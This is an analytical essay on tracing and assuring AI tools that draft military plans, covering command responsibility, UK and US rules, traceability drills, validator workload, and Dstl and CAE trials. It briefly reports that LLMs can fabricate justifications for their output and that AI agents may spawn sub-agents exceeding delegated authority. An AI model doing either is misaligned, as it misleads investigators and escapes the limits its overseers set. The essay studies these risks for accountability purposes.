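Suppose the brigade's order describes a ferry landing on the far bank as free of civilians. The brigade's artillery fires on the landing and kills villagers waiting for a boat.

Legal responsibility falls first on the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on autonomous military cyber systems, bases this on Article 4 of the international articles on state responsibility, which attributes the conduct of any state organ to the state. This applies whether an officer or a program carried out the action. Individuals can also be criminally liable. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes commanders liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The paper argues that this test fits autonomous systems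 badly, because a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning. Planning is slower, so there are hours for a warning to reach the commander, but it still may not if the tool's summary omits the report that contains it.

Lawyers call the Article 28 rule command responsibility. The armed forces use the term more broadly, so a commander also answers to superiors for honest mistakes that break no law. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine on this broader meaning. The doctrine lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has, and deciding and leading as things a commander does.

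*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour, and to link the outcome to the people responsible.

AI drafting does not change the law or the commander's duty, because the same commander still signs the same kind of order. It changes what an investigator finds when tracing how the order was written. Consider an order with a line about civilians at a ferry. In a staff without the tool, an intelligence captain wrote the line and can name the patrol report it came from. In a staff with the tool, a lieutenant asked for a summary of 40 reports, and the tool shortened "no civilians seen before dawn" to "no civilians". The operations officer pasted the summary into the draft, and a third officer approved the annex. All three officers acted reasonably, but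 none of them wrote the line.

Asking the tool afterwards why it wrote the line does not establish the reason, because the tool composes a new answer, and CSET warns that LLMs can fabricate justifications. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, so a brigade investigating a two-month-old order could also be questioning a different model from the one that drafted it.

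### The nearest human

When nobody can trace an error, people still blame someone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

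One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to take over when the aircraft's behavior was hardest to understand. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. In the brigade, the blame would most likely fall on the officer who approved the annex at two in the morning.

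Philosophers also worry that nobody will be responsible at all. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of LLMs in military decisions, describes a "responsibility gap", in which people and machines share work in ways that obscure who is responsible. A headquarters can have both problems at once. For example, an inquiry could punish the officer who approved the annex, while the setting that removed "before dawn" stays in place because nobody was responsible for it.

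Soldiers reply that commanders have never written their own plans. Colonels sign orders drafted by captains they barely know, and cannot escape blame by saying that a captain wrote the order. If commanders remain responsible when they delegate the drafting to a captain, they can also remain responsible when they delegate it to software.

Hepworth and colleagues develop a version of this reply for military robots. They argue that accountability should rest on a whole team's controls, such as clear intent and limits on delegated authority, rather than on one person's direct control of a machine. In their fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an unmanned vehicle that must report any detour adding more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander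 approves it afterwards.

The reply establishes who is responsible, but not how that person can find out what went wrong. The commander in the example could judge the detour only because the vehicle reported it and gave a figure to compare with a limit. A drafting tool that shortens a sentence doesn't report a deviation. A captain is easier to hold to account than a tool because the colonel can ask where a line came from, and the captain knows the colonel may ask. If a headquarters cannot trace how its plans were written, an inquiry can still use command responsibility to decide whom to blame, but that does little to prevent the next mistake.

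British policy accepts part of Elish's point. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, states that the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour. Those who govern the system must identify the people responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of its training data.

### What the rules require before fielding

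The best-known American rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), governs weapons that can select and attack targets on their own but does not cover planning tools. With some exceptions, mainly for defensive systems, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before it is fielded. They verify that tests have been realistic, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that someone will monitor changes in its use. They also need evidence that the weapon, its displays, the doctrine and the training together allow commanders to exercise appropriate judgement.

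An assessment of a planning tool needs a check much like that last one. But the directive covers only weapons, so these officials never review a tool that only drafts courses of action. Even for weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that none had yet been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The deputy secretary can also waive it in cases of urgent military need.

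The exclusion makes the line between weapons and planning tools look clearer than it is. The directive covers weapon systems that identify or prioritise potential targets for an operator. The Department of War describes Agent Network as support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so similar target-ranking software could be part of either a weapon or a planning tool. Only the weapon would clearly fall under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

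Extending the directive to planning tools unchanged would work badly. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. A requirement to break off an attack that exceeds its time and area limits is irrelevant to software that writes paragraphs. The directive's definition of fielding would suit planning tools, however, because it covers any operational use, even of a system that came from a prototyping project, which is how new software often arrives.

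The five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 for all its AI also cover planning tools. One of them is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant people understand the technology and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation. A tool could meet that standard even if nobody in the brigade could say where a particular line in a plan came from. In 2023, the Pentagon's AI office turned the principles into a Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary set of questions and worksheets for AI projects that includes a step on logging for traceability.

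In its 2026 strategy, by contrast, the Department of War lists testing and certification among the areas where it wants to eliminate "blockers", and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. It also orders its AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The strategy memorandum does not mention the toolkit or the 2020 principles by name, so their standing is uncertain. In remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws", a definition that keeps legality but omits traceability.

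According to the strategy, moving too slowly is now the greater danger, and putting tools in users' hands brings feedback within days. That feedback could expose planning problems if someone looked for them. But the strategy tracks speed of deployment, operational cycle times, usage and effect on the mission. A staff could lose track of who wrote its plans without any of these measures getting worse. The pressure to move quickly has continued since. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

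Britain's rules in JSP 936 explicitly cover decision-support software for developing courses of action and planning logistics. They exempt common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot, but only where the resulting material carries little risk. An officer who drafts a battle plan with an office chatbot is therefore not covered by the exemption.

The Ministry of Defence requires projects to assess their ethical risks at the outset. Who must approve those risks depends on how serious they remain after safeguards. The organisation concerned, such as one of the armed services, can approve minor and moderate risks, while critical ones go to a top civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Projects must also analyse how they divide functions between people and AI to ensure that the division leaves no gap in accountability.

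JSP 936 requires a label on any document that AI helped to produce. This label does little for traceability, because an order with 21 annexes could carry it on every page without showing which lines the tool wrote. A more useful provision is that projects should identify alternative sources for any advice the AI gives, and where those sources come from, to show how much the AI influences the user. However, the word "should" in JSP 936 means that this is recommended practice, not a requirement.

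A cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that the rules require continued assurance whenever a developer modifies a model, but that procurement has yet to turn this requirement into concrete terms.

NATO's principles for AI in defence cover planning tools. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) lists the six principles as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles are commitments and do not include a test of compliance. According to the Ministry of Defence, a NATO review board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could supply one.

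It is harder to say where legal reviews fit. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own directives require legal reviews of weapons.

Software that influences whom a force attacks is more plausibly a means or method of warfare than software that formats annexes, which hardly qualifies. Müller and colleagues say that AI advising on a decision to go to war arguably needs a legal review. They add that the reviewers could not reach a conclusive answer, since nobody can determine in advance everything the system will do. Even a favourable review would show only that armed forces can use the tool lawfully, and a brigade that used it might still be unable to explain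 its own order.

### The people who connect the tool

Integrators are the people who fit a developer's system into the user's organisation. Müller and colleagues observe that after a failure, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators' choices.

The integrator of a planning tool may decide which reports the software can search, how often it updates the river level and how long a summary can be. In the ferry landing case, a limit of one line per location could have removed the words "before dawn". Neither the developer, who built a model that summarises on request, nor the lieutenant, who requested a summary, chose that limit.

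Officers' own preferences can add to the problem. Müller and colleagues cite American planning systems from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible method. An integrator who gives them a simple form also decides what the form leaves out.

Integrators may see a problem but be unable to fix it. Some are outside consultants, whom a senior officer can overrule or dismiss, and differences in rank can keep them silent. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training, higher standing and clear accountability rules for them. Their argument is conceptual, and it concerns decisions to go to war, which are rare and hard to judge afterwards. A brigade plans repeatedly, so an assessor can test the point directly by changing the summary limit and running the same reports through the tool again.

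The rules only partly provide for this role. The US strategy requires each service chief and combatant commander to appoint an AI Integration Lead, but the Lead's main task is to develop AI alongside new ways of fighting. JSP 936 comes closer by requiring the senior officer for responsible AI in the receiving organisation to understand and accept the risk when a tool passes from development to operational use.

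*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out an Australian scheme in which officers would document every delegation and transfer of accountability. The paper also warns that an AI system may create further agents that exceed the authority delegated to it, a risk for any headquarters whose tools use agents. An assessor of a planning tool can start by asking for a list of its settings and the name of the person who chose each one.

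### The reconstruction drill

An assessor can test traceability with a reconstruction drill. After an exercise, an officer from another headquarters takes ten decisions from the issued order and tries to trace each to its source, author and approver. The source is the report or instruction the decision is based on. The author is whoever first put the decision into words. If that was the tool, the record should show the model version, the prompt and the officer who gave it. The approver is the person who accepted the decision and had the authority to do so.

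The assessor should draw the ten decisions at random and include some assumptions, because if the staff chooses them, it will offer the ones it remembers arguing about. The outsider works from the records before interviewing anyone, which shows how much depends on memory. Each trace has a time limit, perhaps 20 minutes, because a brigade in combat cannot wait a week for an answer.

The figure to report is the number of decisions an outsider can fully trace, rather than the share of links found. Ten decisions have 30 links. An outsider who finds 24 of them has found 80 per cent, but if the six missing links belong to six different decisions, the outsider has fully traced only four of the ten. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a staff that can trace only 74 per cent of its decisions would still pass on all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

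The outsider also has to read each source, because a tool can cite a real report for a claim that the report does not support. Checking only that the patrol report on the ferry exists, for example, would miss this error.

A technical log may show that an officer clicked "accept" at 02:14, but not why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* therefore adds explicit records of people's decisions, kept in storage where entries can be added but not changed. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but exempts those used only for military purposes, so armed forces have to impose the requirement on themselves.

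Staffs without AI also lose track of their decisions, because commanders settle matters in corridors and officers delete drafts. The assessor should run the same drill on a staff without the tool. The staff using a tool with good logs may well do better. The drill is also worth repeating after some of the officers have moved to other posts.

The result can be used directly as evidence in the case for fielding. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for American defence projects, organises evidence around explicit claims about a system. A suitable claim would be that an outsider can trace any decision in the order within 20 minutes.

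### Fifty-four seconds per statement

One brigade has proposed using validators, named people who must each check a given AI-drafted product before the headquarters issues it. This puts a person between the tool and the order, but a validator who has no real chance to refuse can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the tool's mistakes. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, calls this risk "human oversight nominalism", meaning oversight in name only.

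Suppose an order contains 200 AI-drafted statements, and three validators have one hour to check them:

3 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 200 statements = 54 seconds per statement

An officer can read a statement and judge whether it sounds right in 54 seconds, but can rarely find the original report and compare the two in that time. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking all 200 statements takes 1,000 minutes, or more than five and a half hours for three people working at once.

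The average also applies only if any validator can check any statement. If half of the statements concern bridging and only the engineer can judge them, the engineer has 36 seconds for each, while the other two validators have 72 seconds for each of the rest. Having two people check every statement would cut the average to 27 seconds.

Validators could concentrate on the statements that matter most. Spending five minutes on each of 30 critical statements would use 150 of their combined 180 minutes and leave about 11 seconds for each of the other 170. This works only if they pick the right 30, and they might mistake "no civilians at the ferry landing" for routine detail. The tool could also show the source passage beside each statement. If this cut each check from five minutes to one, the three validators could check all 200 statements in about 67 minutes each, slightly more than the 60 they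 have.

Validators also need the authority to refuse. The assessor should ask them what happens if they reject a statement at 03:00 when the order is due at 04:00, and who can overrule them. A better test is to plant an error during an exercise and see whether the order is delayed. A captain is unlikely to hold up a colonel's order unless the colonel has given permission in advance. An absence of refusals in the records may mean that the drafts are good, or that the validators have learned that refusing is pointless.

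CSET recommends that units appoint a Responsible AI Officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as they already report accidents. That officer could also record refusals.

### Statements nobody can explain

The assessor can also count the AI-drafted statements in the issued order that nobody can explain. For each statement in a sample, the assessor asks the officer responsible for its subject why the order includes it and what would change if it were false. The officer may consult colleagues and documents, but not the tool. If nobody in the headquarters can answer, the statement counts as unexplained.

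Orders contained unexplained text long before AI, much of it copied from earlier orders, so the assessor should ask the same questions about statements that officers drafted. Officers may also invent a plausible reason rather than admit they don't know. The assessor can measure this by mixing in a few statements that never appeared in the order. If officers readily explain those as well, the assessor should put little trust in their other explanations.

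How serious an unexplained statement is depends on its subject. A paragraph on radio procedure can probably stay in the order while someone looks into it. The line about the ferry landing should come out until an officer has read the patrol report and will sign for the line.

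## Trials with mock-ups before the software exists

Assessors can run a reconstruction drill or plant an error only once a staff has a working tool. By then the developer has spent most of the money and settled most of the design. To get evidence earlier, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the UK's Ministry of Defence, had former military planners try out AI planning tools that existed only as mock-ups or rough prototypes. The trials were part of its Machine Speed Command and Control project, between 2021 and 2024.

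This was formative evaluation, which aims to improve a design rather than pass or fail it. Summative evaluation measures how good a system is. In *That's Not Good Science!*, Robinson, Osborne and colleagues (2024) ask why researchers who study how people use computers seem to prefer summative evaluation. The preference is easy to understand in defence, because an official can sign off on a pass mark. A list of faults is more useful to a developer, provided it arrives while the faults are still cheap to fix.

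### From 65 concepts to eight

Dstl's *Serapis Tasking Form*, an order for early work on the project's data systems, gave two reasons for bringing AI into C2. AI could run some specialised functions at machine speed, and it could free people in the headquarters by taking on general work such as analysis and planning. The order's core price was about £515,000. Dstl (2022) also awarded the defence company QinetiQ a £2.8 million contract for about ten months' work on the project. Those sums covered more than the trials, but assessment at this stage needs its own budget.

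The trials concerned the operational level of war, well above the brigade at the river crossing. At this level, a headquarters turns strategic goals into a campaign for the forces below it. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues explain in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* that such planning is hard for AI because it depends on judgement and unwritten expertise.

The team began with 65 concepts, each a different way of carrying out some part of planning. Some would have changed current practice slightly and others would have transformed it, and the team broadly expected the larger changes to bring larger benefits. It chose eight after discussions with Dstl and the ministry's centre for concepts and doctrine, and rejected the other 57 on expert opinion, without a trial.

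The team then turned each remaining concept into several designs that assigned each planning activity to people, an AI agent or both. Some designs were alternatives to each other, and others covered successive stages of the same work. In every design, planners had to lead with agents supporting them, agents had to explain their output, and that output had to avoid overwhelming the planners. These rules are sensible, but they meant that no trial could show what happens when an agent leads.

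Experts can review a design while it is still a document. Attfield, Leggatt and colleagues, in *Assessing novel C2 socio-technical AI enabled planning concepts*, list several ways to do this. In a cognitive walkthrough, for example, reviewers work through a task step by step, using set questions to judge whether a newcomer could use the system without training. The project's planners and researchers talked through design briefs in a similar way. Such a review can expose a missing function or a confusing screen, but it cannot show how two planners will argue when an unexpected suggestion appears. To observe that, someone has to simulate the tool's responses.

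### A hidden person in place of the software

In a Wizard of Oz trial, a hidden person, the wizard, plays the part of software that nobody has built yet. Horizon CDT's *Performing the Wizards of Oz* (2020) describes a trial with a voice-controlled robot vacuum cleaner. The participant speaks to the robot, the wizard makes it respond, and another researcher stands beside the participant and talks as if the robot had understood. The wizard has to respond quickly and consistently, and only in ways that such a robot plausibly could. In a thesis on the method, Li found that researchers had struggled to keep their wizards consistent enough for reliable results.

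Air traffic control has the same need for early evidence. The University of York's *Wizard of Oz prototyping for automated decision-making tools in air traffic control* is examining whether the method can help develop and test such tools, since the usual simulations need special facilities and skilled staff.

The Dstl project tried the method on two concepts. The first, Auto-Piggery, is named after a diagram of how different people see the same pig, which is a pet to a child, a patient to a vet and income to a farmer. A campaign planner similarly has to understand how governments, militias and aid agencies each see a situation, because any group the plan overlooks may react unexpectedly.

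For the mock-up, the team used ChatGPT to write content for a scenario called Azulindi and prepared clickable displays, each covering one type of stakeholder. Two planners talked over a recorded video call. They sent requests by chat to a researcher playing the part of the software, who gave them the matching display to explore.

The second concept, Hey Socrates, is a tool that follows a planning discussion, compares it with a model of good practice and asks about omissions and unresolved points. In the trial, planners spent two hours on a centre of gravity analysis, which identifies the main source of an actor's power. Hidden researchers listened and occasionally posted questions in the chat, following written guidelines. Such a tool might have asked the brigade's headquarters staff how they knew the river would not rise.

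Attfield and colleagues concluded that the method suits conversational tools better than tools built around shared maps and diagrams. A wizard can type a reply to almost anything the planners say but can show only displays prepared beforehand, so planners testing a visual tool have to stay on a path the researchers laid out. They may find this frustrating, and the preparation commits the team to a detailed design before anyone has tried it. Auto-Piggery needed more preparation than Hey Socrates and gave its users less freedom. Attfield and colleagues recommend trying concepts like Auto-Piggery in a simpler form first.

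They also warn that the method can bias a project towards tools that behave like people. If chat is the easiest interface to mock up, most of the early evidence will be about chat tools, and they will look like the safest choice. Yet much headquarters work is done with maps, overlays and tables, and an officer who wants to move a boundary on a map may not want to do it by talking to a chatbot.

There is less reason to use a hidden person to simulate the tool now than there was then. A developer in late 2026 could probably build a working version of Hey Socrates very quickly by giving a current LLM the same written guidelines. A hidden person is still useful when the tool would need data that hasn't been collected or access to systems that aren't yet connected.

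A wizard can also make mistakes on purpose. In the river example, the wizard could leave the village that uses the ferry off the stakeholder display and see whether the planners notice. The method is well suited to such tests because the evaluator chooses the error and its timing, and can repeat both exactly with the next group.

### Two prototypes and the invasion of Sicily

The project's best evidence came from laboratory tests of two working prototypes in January and March 2024. Two former operational-level planners used the prototypes to plan Operation Husky, the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. The prototypes drew on historical documents and on material from an earlier week in which the team planned the same operation.

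A second agent, called Tinman, carried requests between the planners and each prototype. Tinman was unfinished, so hidden researchers still played part of its role.

Stakeholder Mapper was a working version of Auto-Piggery. The planners named an issue, such as a possible Allied move, or accepted one that Tinman suggested from their conversation. The software identified the people and organisations with an interest in the issue, retrieved relevant passages from the documents and used an LLM, Falcon 40B, to describe each one's interests. It showed the results in an interactive diagram, where the planners could check the source passages. This took 10 to 15 minutes, during which the planners continued their own discussion.

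The diagram included stakeholders that the planners had not considered or did not know about, even though they had already spent a week on the operation. It prompted a lot of discussion, much of it about how each party might react if events went differently. Because the planners no longer had to search the documents for new stakeholders, they could spend the time interpreting what they had.

Support to Operational Design had the more creative task of proposing decisive conditions, which are circumstances or events that give a commander a marked advantage or contribute materially to an objective. For Sicily, one might be that the Allies control a port large enough to supply their armies. The software produced a long list of candidates, each with its sources, and checked them against guidelines the researchers had drawn up with expert planners.

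The planners found some of the candidates new and useful, and discussing them made the two people at the table defend their own ideas.

 

They also judged many of the others "too deductive". Their own method starts from the critical vulnerabilities of the enemy or the situation and looks for an idea that would make the goal achievable. The project had recorded too little about those vulnerabilities, so the software worked mainly from the desired end state. A list made that way tends to restate the goal in smaller pieces. For example, securing Sicily requires defeating the enemy forces on the island, but a planner already knows that. Other candidates were at the tactical level, which Turner and colleagues attribute to the tactical focus of some source documents.

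The planners therefore spent extra time working out where the candidates had come from and which were worth keeping. Turner and colleagues report both this extra work and the reduction in analysis, but they timed neither, so the net effect on workload is unknown. A stronger LLM might not solve the problem, because the missing information was in the planners' conversations, not in the files.

The planners also had fewer doubts about Stakeholder Mapper than about the other prototype. Turner and colleagues suggest that this was because Stakeholder Mapper did an analyst's job, while the other tool acted as a fellow planner. Another possible explanation is that weak output from Stakeholder Mapper was harder to spot. The planners knew exactly how to derive a decisive condition and could see when the software had done it badly, but they had no such procedure for mapping stakeholders.

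Explanations helped the planners trust the output in both trials. Another part of the project measured this effect using StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players cannot see most of the enemy's forces. Sanchez reports in *Human augmentation by AI agents in C2* that employees of the consultancy Cambridge Consultants rated three displays of an AI's predictions about the enemy. The display without explanations was at first rated about as reliable as the graphical one, but its rating fell to 2.1 out of 5 by the fourth stage of the game, while the graphical display stayed above 3 throughout. These ratings show that explanations made the AI seem more reliable, but they do not measure whether people trusted it at the right moments.

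### What two planners can show

Turner and colleagues conclude that planners and agents together were more effective than either would have been alone. To test that claim, judges would have to compare products made by the planners alone, the agents alone and the two together, without knowing which was which. The trials relied on observation and on discussion with the planners afterwards. They support the narrower claim that two experts found some of the output useful and talked more about certain questions because of it.

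The two planners were also members of the research team. They had led the earlier planning week and produced some of the data the software used. Turner and colleagues note that planners who know the scenario well can tell good output from bad, but depend less on the tool than an officer facing a new crisis would. Their membership of the team is a further problem, because people tend to judge a project favorably when they have helped to build it.

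The wording of the questions also favoured positive answers. The researchers asked in what ways Stakeholder Mapper developed understanding, which assumes that it did. One of their questions about the other prototype was more open: how did effectiveness change when the agent was introduced? The team then drew a "benefits map" for each tool, a diagram with no natural place for harms. They reported the extra time spent on the deductive candidates as a condition on a benefit.

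Turner and colleagues left the search for what they call disbenefits to later trials in more realistic settings. They consider this search critical to deciding whether a headquarters is ready for such a tool. The researchers could have found some harms sooner with little extra effort, for example by recording the planners' own decisive conditions before showing them the software's.

Stakeholder Mapper needed 10 to 15 minutes to answer, and the planners kept developing their own ideas while they waited. That probably gave them some protection against anchoring, so the delay may have hidden a harm. A current LLM could answer in seconds, and a new trial with one might find both better output and more anchoring.

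Evaluators usually have to trade evidence quality against ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles real use. In a laboratory, they can give every group the same inputs and change one thing at a time, but the participants are rested and don't face disruptions such as late supply convoys. The pressure is more realistic in an exercise, but so many things change at once that it is hard to tell what the tool contributed.

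The Sicily trials had neither tight controls nor the time pressure and structure of a real headquarters, and Turner and colleagues expected the level of evidence to be low. They defend the approach as a first step, since nobody had used these tools before and a strict experiment might have tested the wrong thing. That is a good reason to run such a trial before an experiment, but it doesn't justify fielding a tool based on the result.

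### Useful or accurate

Turner and colleagues also argue that accuracy is a poor measure for most operational planning, and that it is unreasonable to demand it of AI. Complex problems have no correct formulation, they argue, and although one plan may be better than another, people can tell only in retrospect. In their view, a planning tool is worth using if it stimulates thought and helps planners produce plausible insights and sound, compelling plans. In a talk with the same title, Turner, Roberts and colleagues (2024) said the output is valuable for its novelty rather than its accuracy, "when used by expert planners".

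The planners in the Sicily trials did not reject output for being inaccurate. Scoring the tool on accuracy would have penalized a far-fetched suggestion that led them to a better idea, and rewarded output that repeated what everyone knew.

Testing whether an LLM's suggestions are useful can miss errors, because the errors are often plausible and well written. A plan contains judgements, such as whether the Allies should seize a port first, and factual claims that can be wrong, such as the port's capacity. Suppose planners adopt ten suggestions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of resting on a false fact. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, even though all ten could have started a useful discussion.

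Turner and colleagues suggest that the standard of accuracy should perhaps be lower here than in fields where an error is critical. But errors in the decisive conditions carry through the rest of the campaign plan, which builds on them. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, good actions cannot rescue a plan whose decisive conditions are wrong. A related objection, from an article in War on the Rocks, is that a plan can be internally logical without settling what matters most, which only a commander can decide.

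A suggestion that is new to two planners in a laboratory stops being new once every headquarters receives it from the same software, and plans may then become less varied. In a planning exercise on disaster relief in Somalia, 40 senior officers on a UK Defence Academy course came up with widely varied solutions, and Mouat judged the results much better for it.

An evaluator can score facts and ideas separately. For facts, an independent checker compares each statement with its source and counts the errors the planners missed. For ideas, the evaluator records which suggestions changed the plan and asks outside planners whether the change improved it. Dstl has worked on the first kind of measure in a six-month study of LLMs that query the output of complex wargames. The study produced a framework for quantifying the accuracy and reliability of the answers (Dstl, 2025).

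### Work since 2024

In their talk, Turner, Roberts and colleagues proposed designing the next versions with serving planners and their headquarters. They wanted trials with an unfamiliar scenario, participants of varying expertise, time pressure and sparse data. British work published since then has addressed other questions. In October 2025, Dstl and the American defence research agency DARPA ran trials with military medics to see whether people delegate more readily to a person or system that shares their priorities. Dstl also supported a later laboratory study of people working with AI.

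The US Army's research laboratory has stayed closer to planning. According to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the laboratory runs regular experiments with soldiers on COA-GPT, a research platform that uses generative AI to help planners generate and compare options. These experiments address one of the main weaknesses of the Sicily trials, where the users came from the research team.

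Ellis (2025), who worked on the Dstl project, argues in *What are all these people doing here?* that this whole line of research has been too cautious. He says researchers usually study a small part of a C2 process, assume that the AI must support a human, and leave the overall process unchanged, so they may miss the chance to cut headquarters staffs radically. He proposes a thought experiment, the Zero Person Headquarters, in which AI and computers perform every function. Researchers would then ask where the idea fails and whether people are needed at those points only for now or permanently.

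Ellis lists legal responsibility, ethical judgement, relations with allies and the loss of unwritten knowledge among the difficulties. A thought experiment cannot measure any of these, but he suggests applying the idea to single branches of a headquarters and using it as a starting point for practical trials. A Wizard of Oz trial could test the idea on one branch before anyone builds the software. Hidden officers could play an entire intelligence section, answering only through a screen, while the evaluator notes each time the rest of the staff asks to speak to a person.

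## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Dstl's Sicily trials had no comparison group, so they could not show how much of the planners' progress was due to the software. A controlled experiment provides that comparison. Researchers give everyone the same task and use chance or a fixed rotation to decide who has the AI and when. None of the experiments below involved a whole headquarters staff, but several tested something a staff does, such as watching a live situation, pooling facts or deciding whether to accept advice.

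### An assistant for guarding a site

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment whose AI tool was closest to a military planning tool. The study came from the simulation company CAE and had a Dstl scientist as a co-author. It tested an LLM assistant on people who had to protect a secure site beside a waterway. Each participant controlled a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Threats appeared on a map at set times, and some turned out to be harmless, such as a lost civilian. Participants investigated a threat by sending any unit to it, and resolved it by sending the right unit or units.

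The assistant consisted of three LLMs. The first used US Army manuals to write a plan for the whole scenario at the start. Whenever the situation changed, the second, which was faster, turned this plan into a suggested next step within about ten seconds. The third answered typed questions. Participants saw only the suggestions and answers, and could ignore both.

Ten CAE employees took part, none with military experience. In a 2×2 repeated-measures design, each participant completed a quiet and a busy scenario, both with and without the assistant. The quiet scenario had five threats, one after another, and the busy one had 14, which could overlap. The researchers varied the order of the four runs so that practice would not favour any one of them. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and after each run they answered questionnaires on workload and usability, and on trust if they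 had used the assistant.

| Average result | Quiet, no assistant | Quiet, assistant | Busy, no assistant | Busy, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds spent looking at the simulation | 363 | 269 | 386 | 312 |
| Workload (0–100, higher is harder) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 75.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |

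In the busy scenario, participants with the assistant left about two more of the 14 threats uninvestigated than those without it. They did not resolve more threats or respond faster. They typed only about one substantial question per run but spent about a fifth of their time watching the assistant, which left them less time for the map. Their trust in it was 52.5 out of 100, compared with 70 in the quiet scenario.

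Yet Price and colleagues, who read the logs but did not score the advice for accuracy, judged most of the suggestions sensible. Among the exceptions, the assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there is water. When a participant asked for more armed units, it confirmed that they were available, though the scenario had only one. Participants could also get it to reveal threats that had not happened yet, because the planning model had access to the scenario files. A panel of officers reading the logs would have caught some of these errors, but could not have known that the participant was missing threats.

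The harm done by the missed threats is less clear. Without the assistant, participants in the busy scenario resolved about half as many threats as they investigated. With it, the ratio was about 62 per cent. Perhaps the suggestions encouraged them to finish one incident before looking for the next, which is a reasonable way to use five units. But until a unit reached a threat, participants couldn't tell whether it was a lost civilian or a vehicle crashing through the gate, so the threats they left uninvestigated might have been serious.

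The paper's conclusion calls task performance "comparable across conditions". That is fair for threats resolved and response times, but not for the number of threats investigated, which fell. The results section describes this fall as a meaningful effect on performance. It is the most important result, and anyone who reads only the summary will miss it.

Some of the printed statistics also cannot be right. The researchers used analysis of variance, which produces an F value, which compares the differences between conditions with the background variation. For the assistant's effect on how long people looked at the event messages, the paper reports an F of 0.37 and a p value of 0.001. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, and an F that small would put it above 0.5. The paired t-tests, which compare each participant's results in two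 conditions, are safer to rely on because their figures agree with one another. For the drop in threats investigated, t is 4.44, which with ten participants gives a p value of about 0.0016. Correcting for four comparisons raises it to 0.006, which matches the printed figure.

The experiment could detect a drop this large with only ten people because each served as their own comparison, but it could not rule out smaller effects. Average workload, for instance, rose in both scenarios. The rise was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, that does not show that the assistant left workload unchanged.

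Price and colleagues point out that the task may have been too simple for advice to help, that the participants were new to everything on the screen, and that the text-heavy display needed more work. The assistant also had no access to the units' locations, so it could not recommend the nearest one. A current LLM connected to the map would probably give better advice, but someone would still have to look away from the map to read it. Adding a condition in which the same window showed ordinary radio messages at the same rate would show whether the AI's advice or the extra reading caused the harm.

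The result applies most directly to the headquarters cell that controls the current fight, where officers watch a live picture. A planner working on an order for the day after tomorrow can spend two minutes reading without missing an intruder. For that planner, the bigger risk may be that the tool replaces a conversation.

### Asking the tool instead of a colleague

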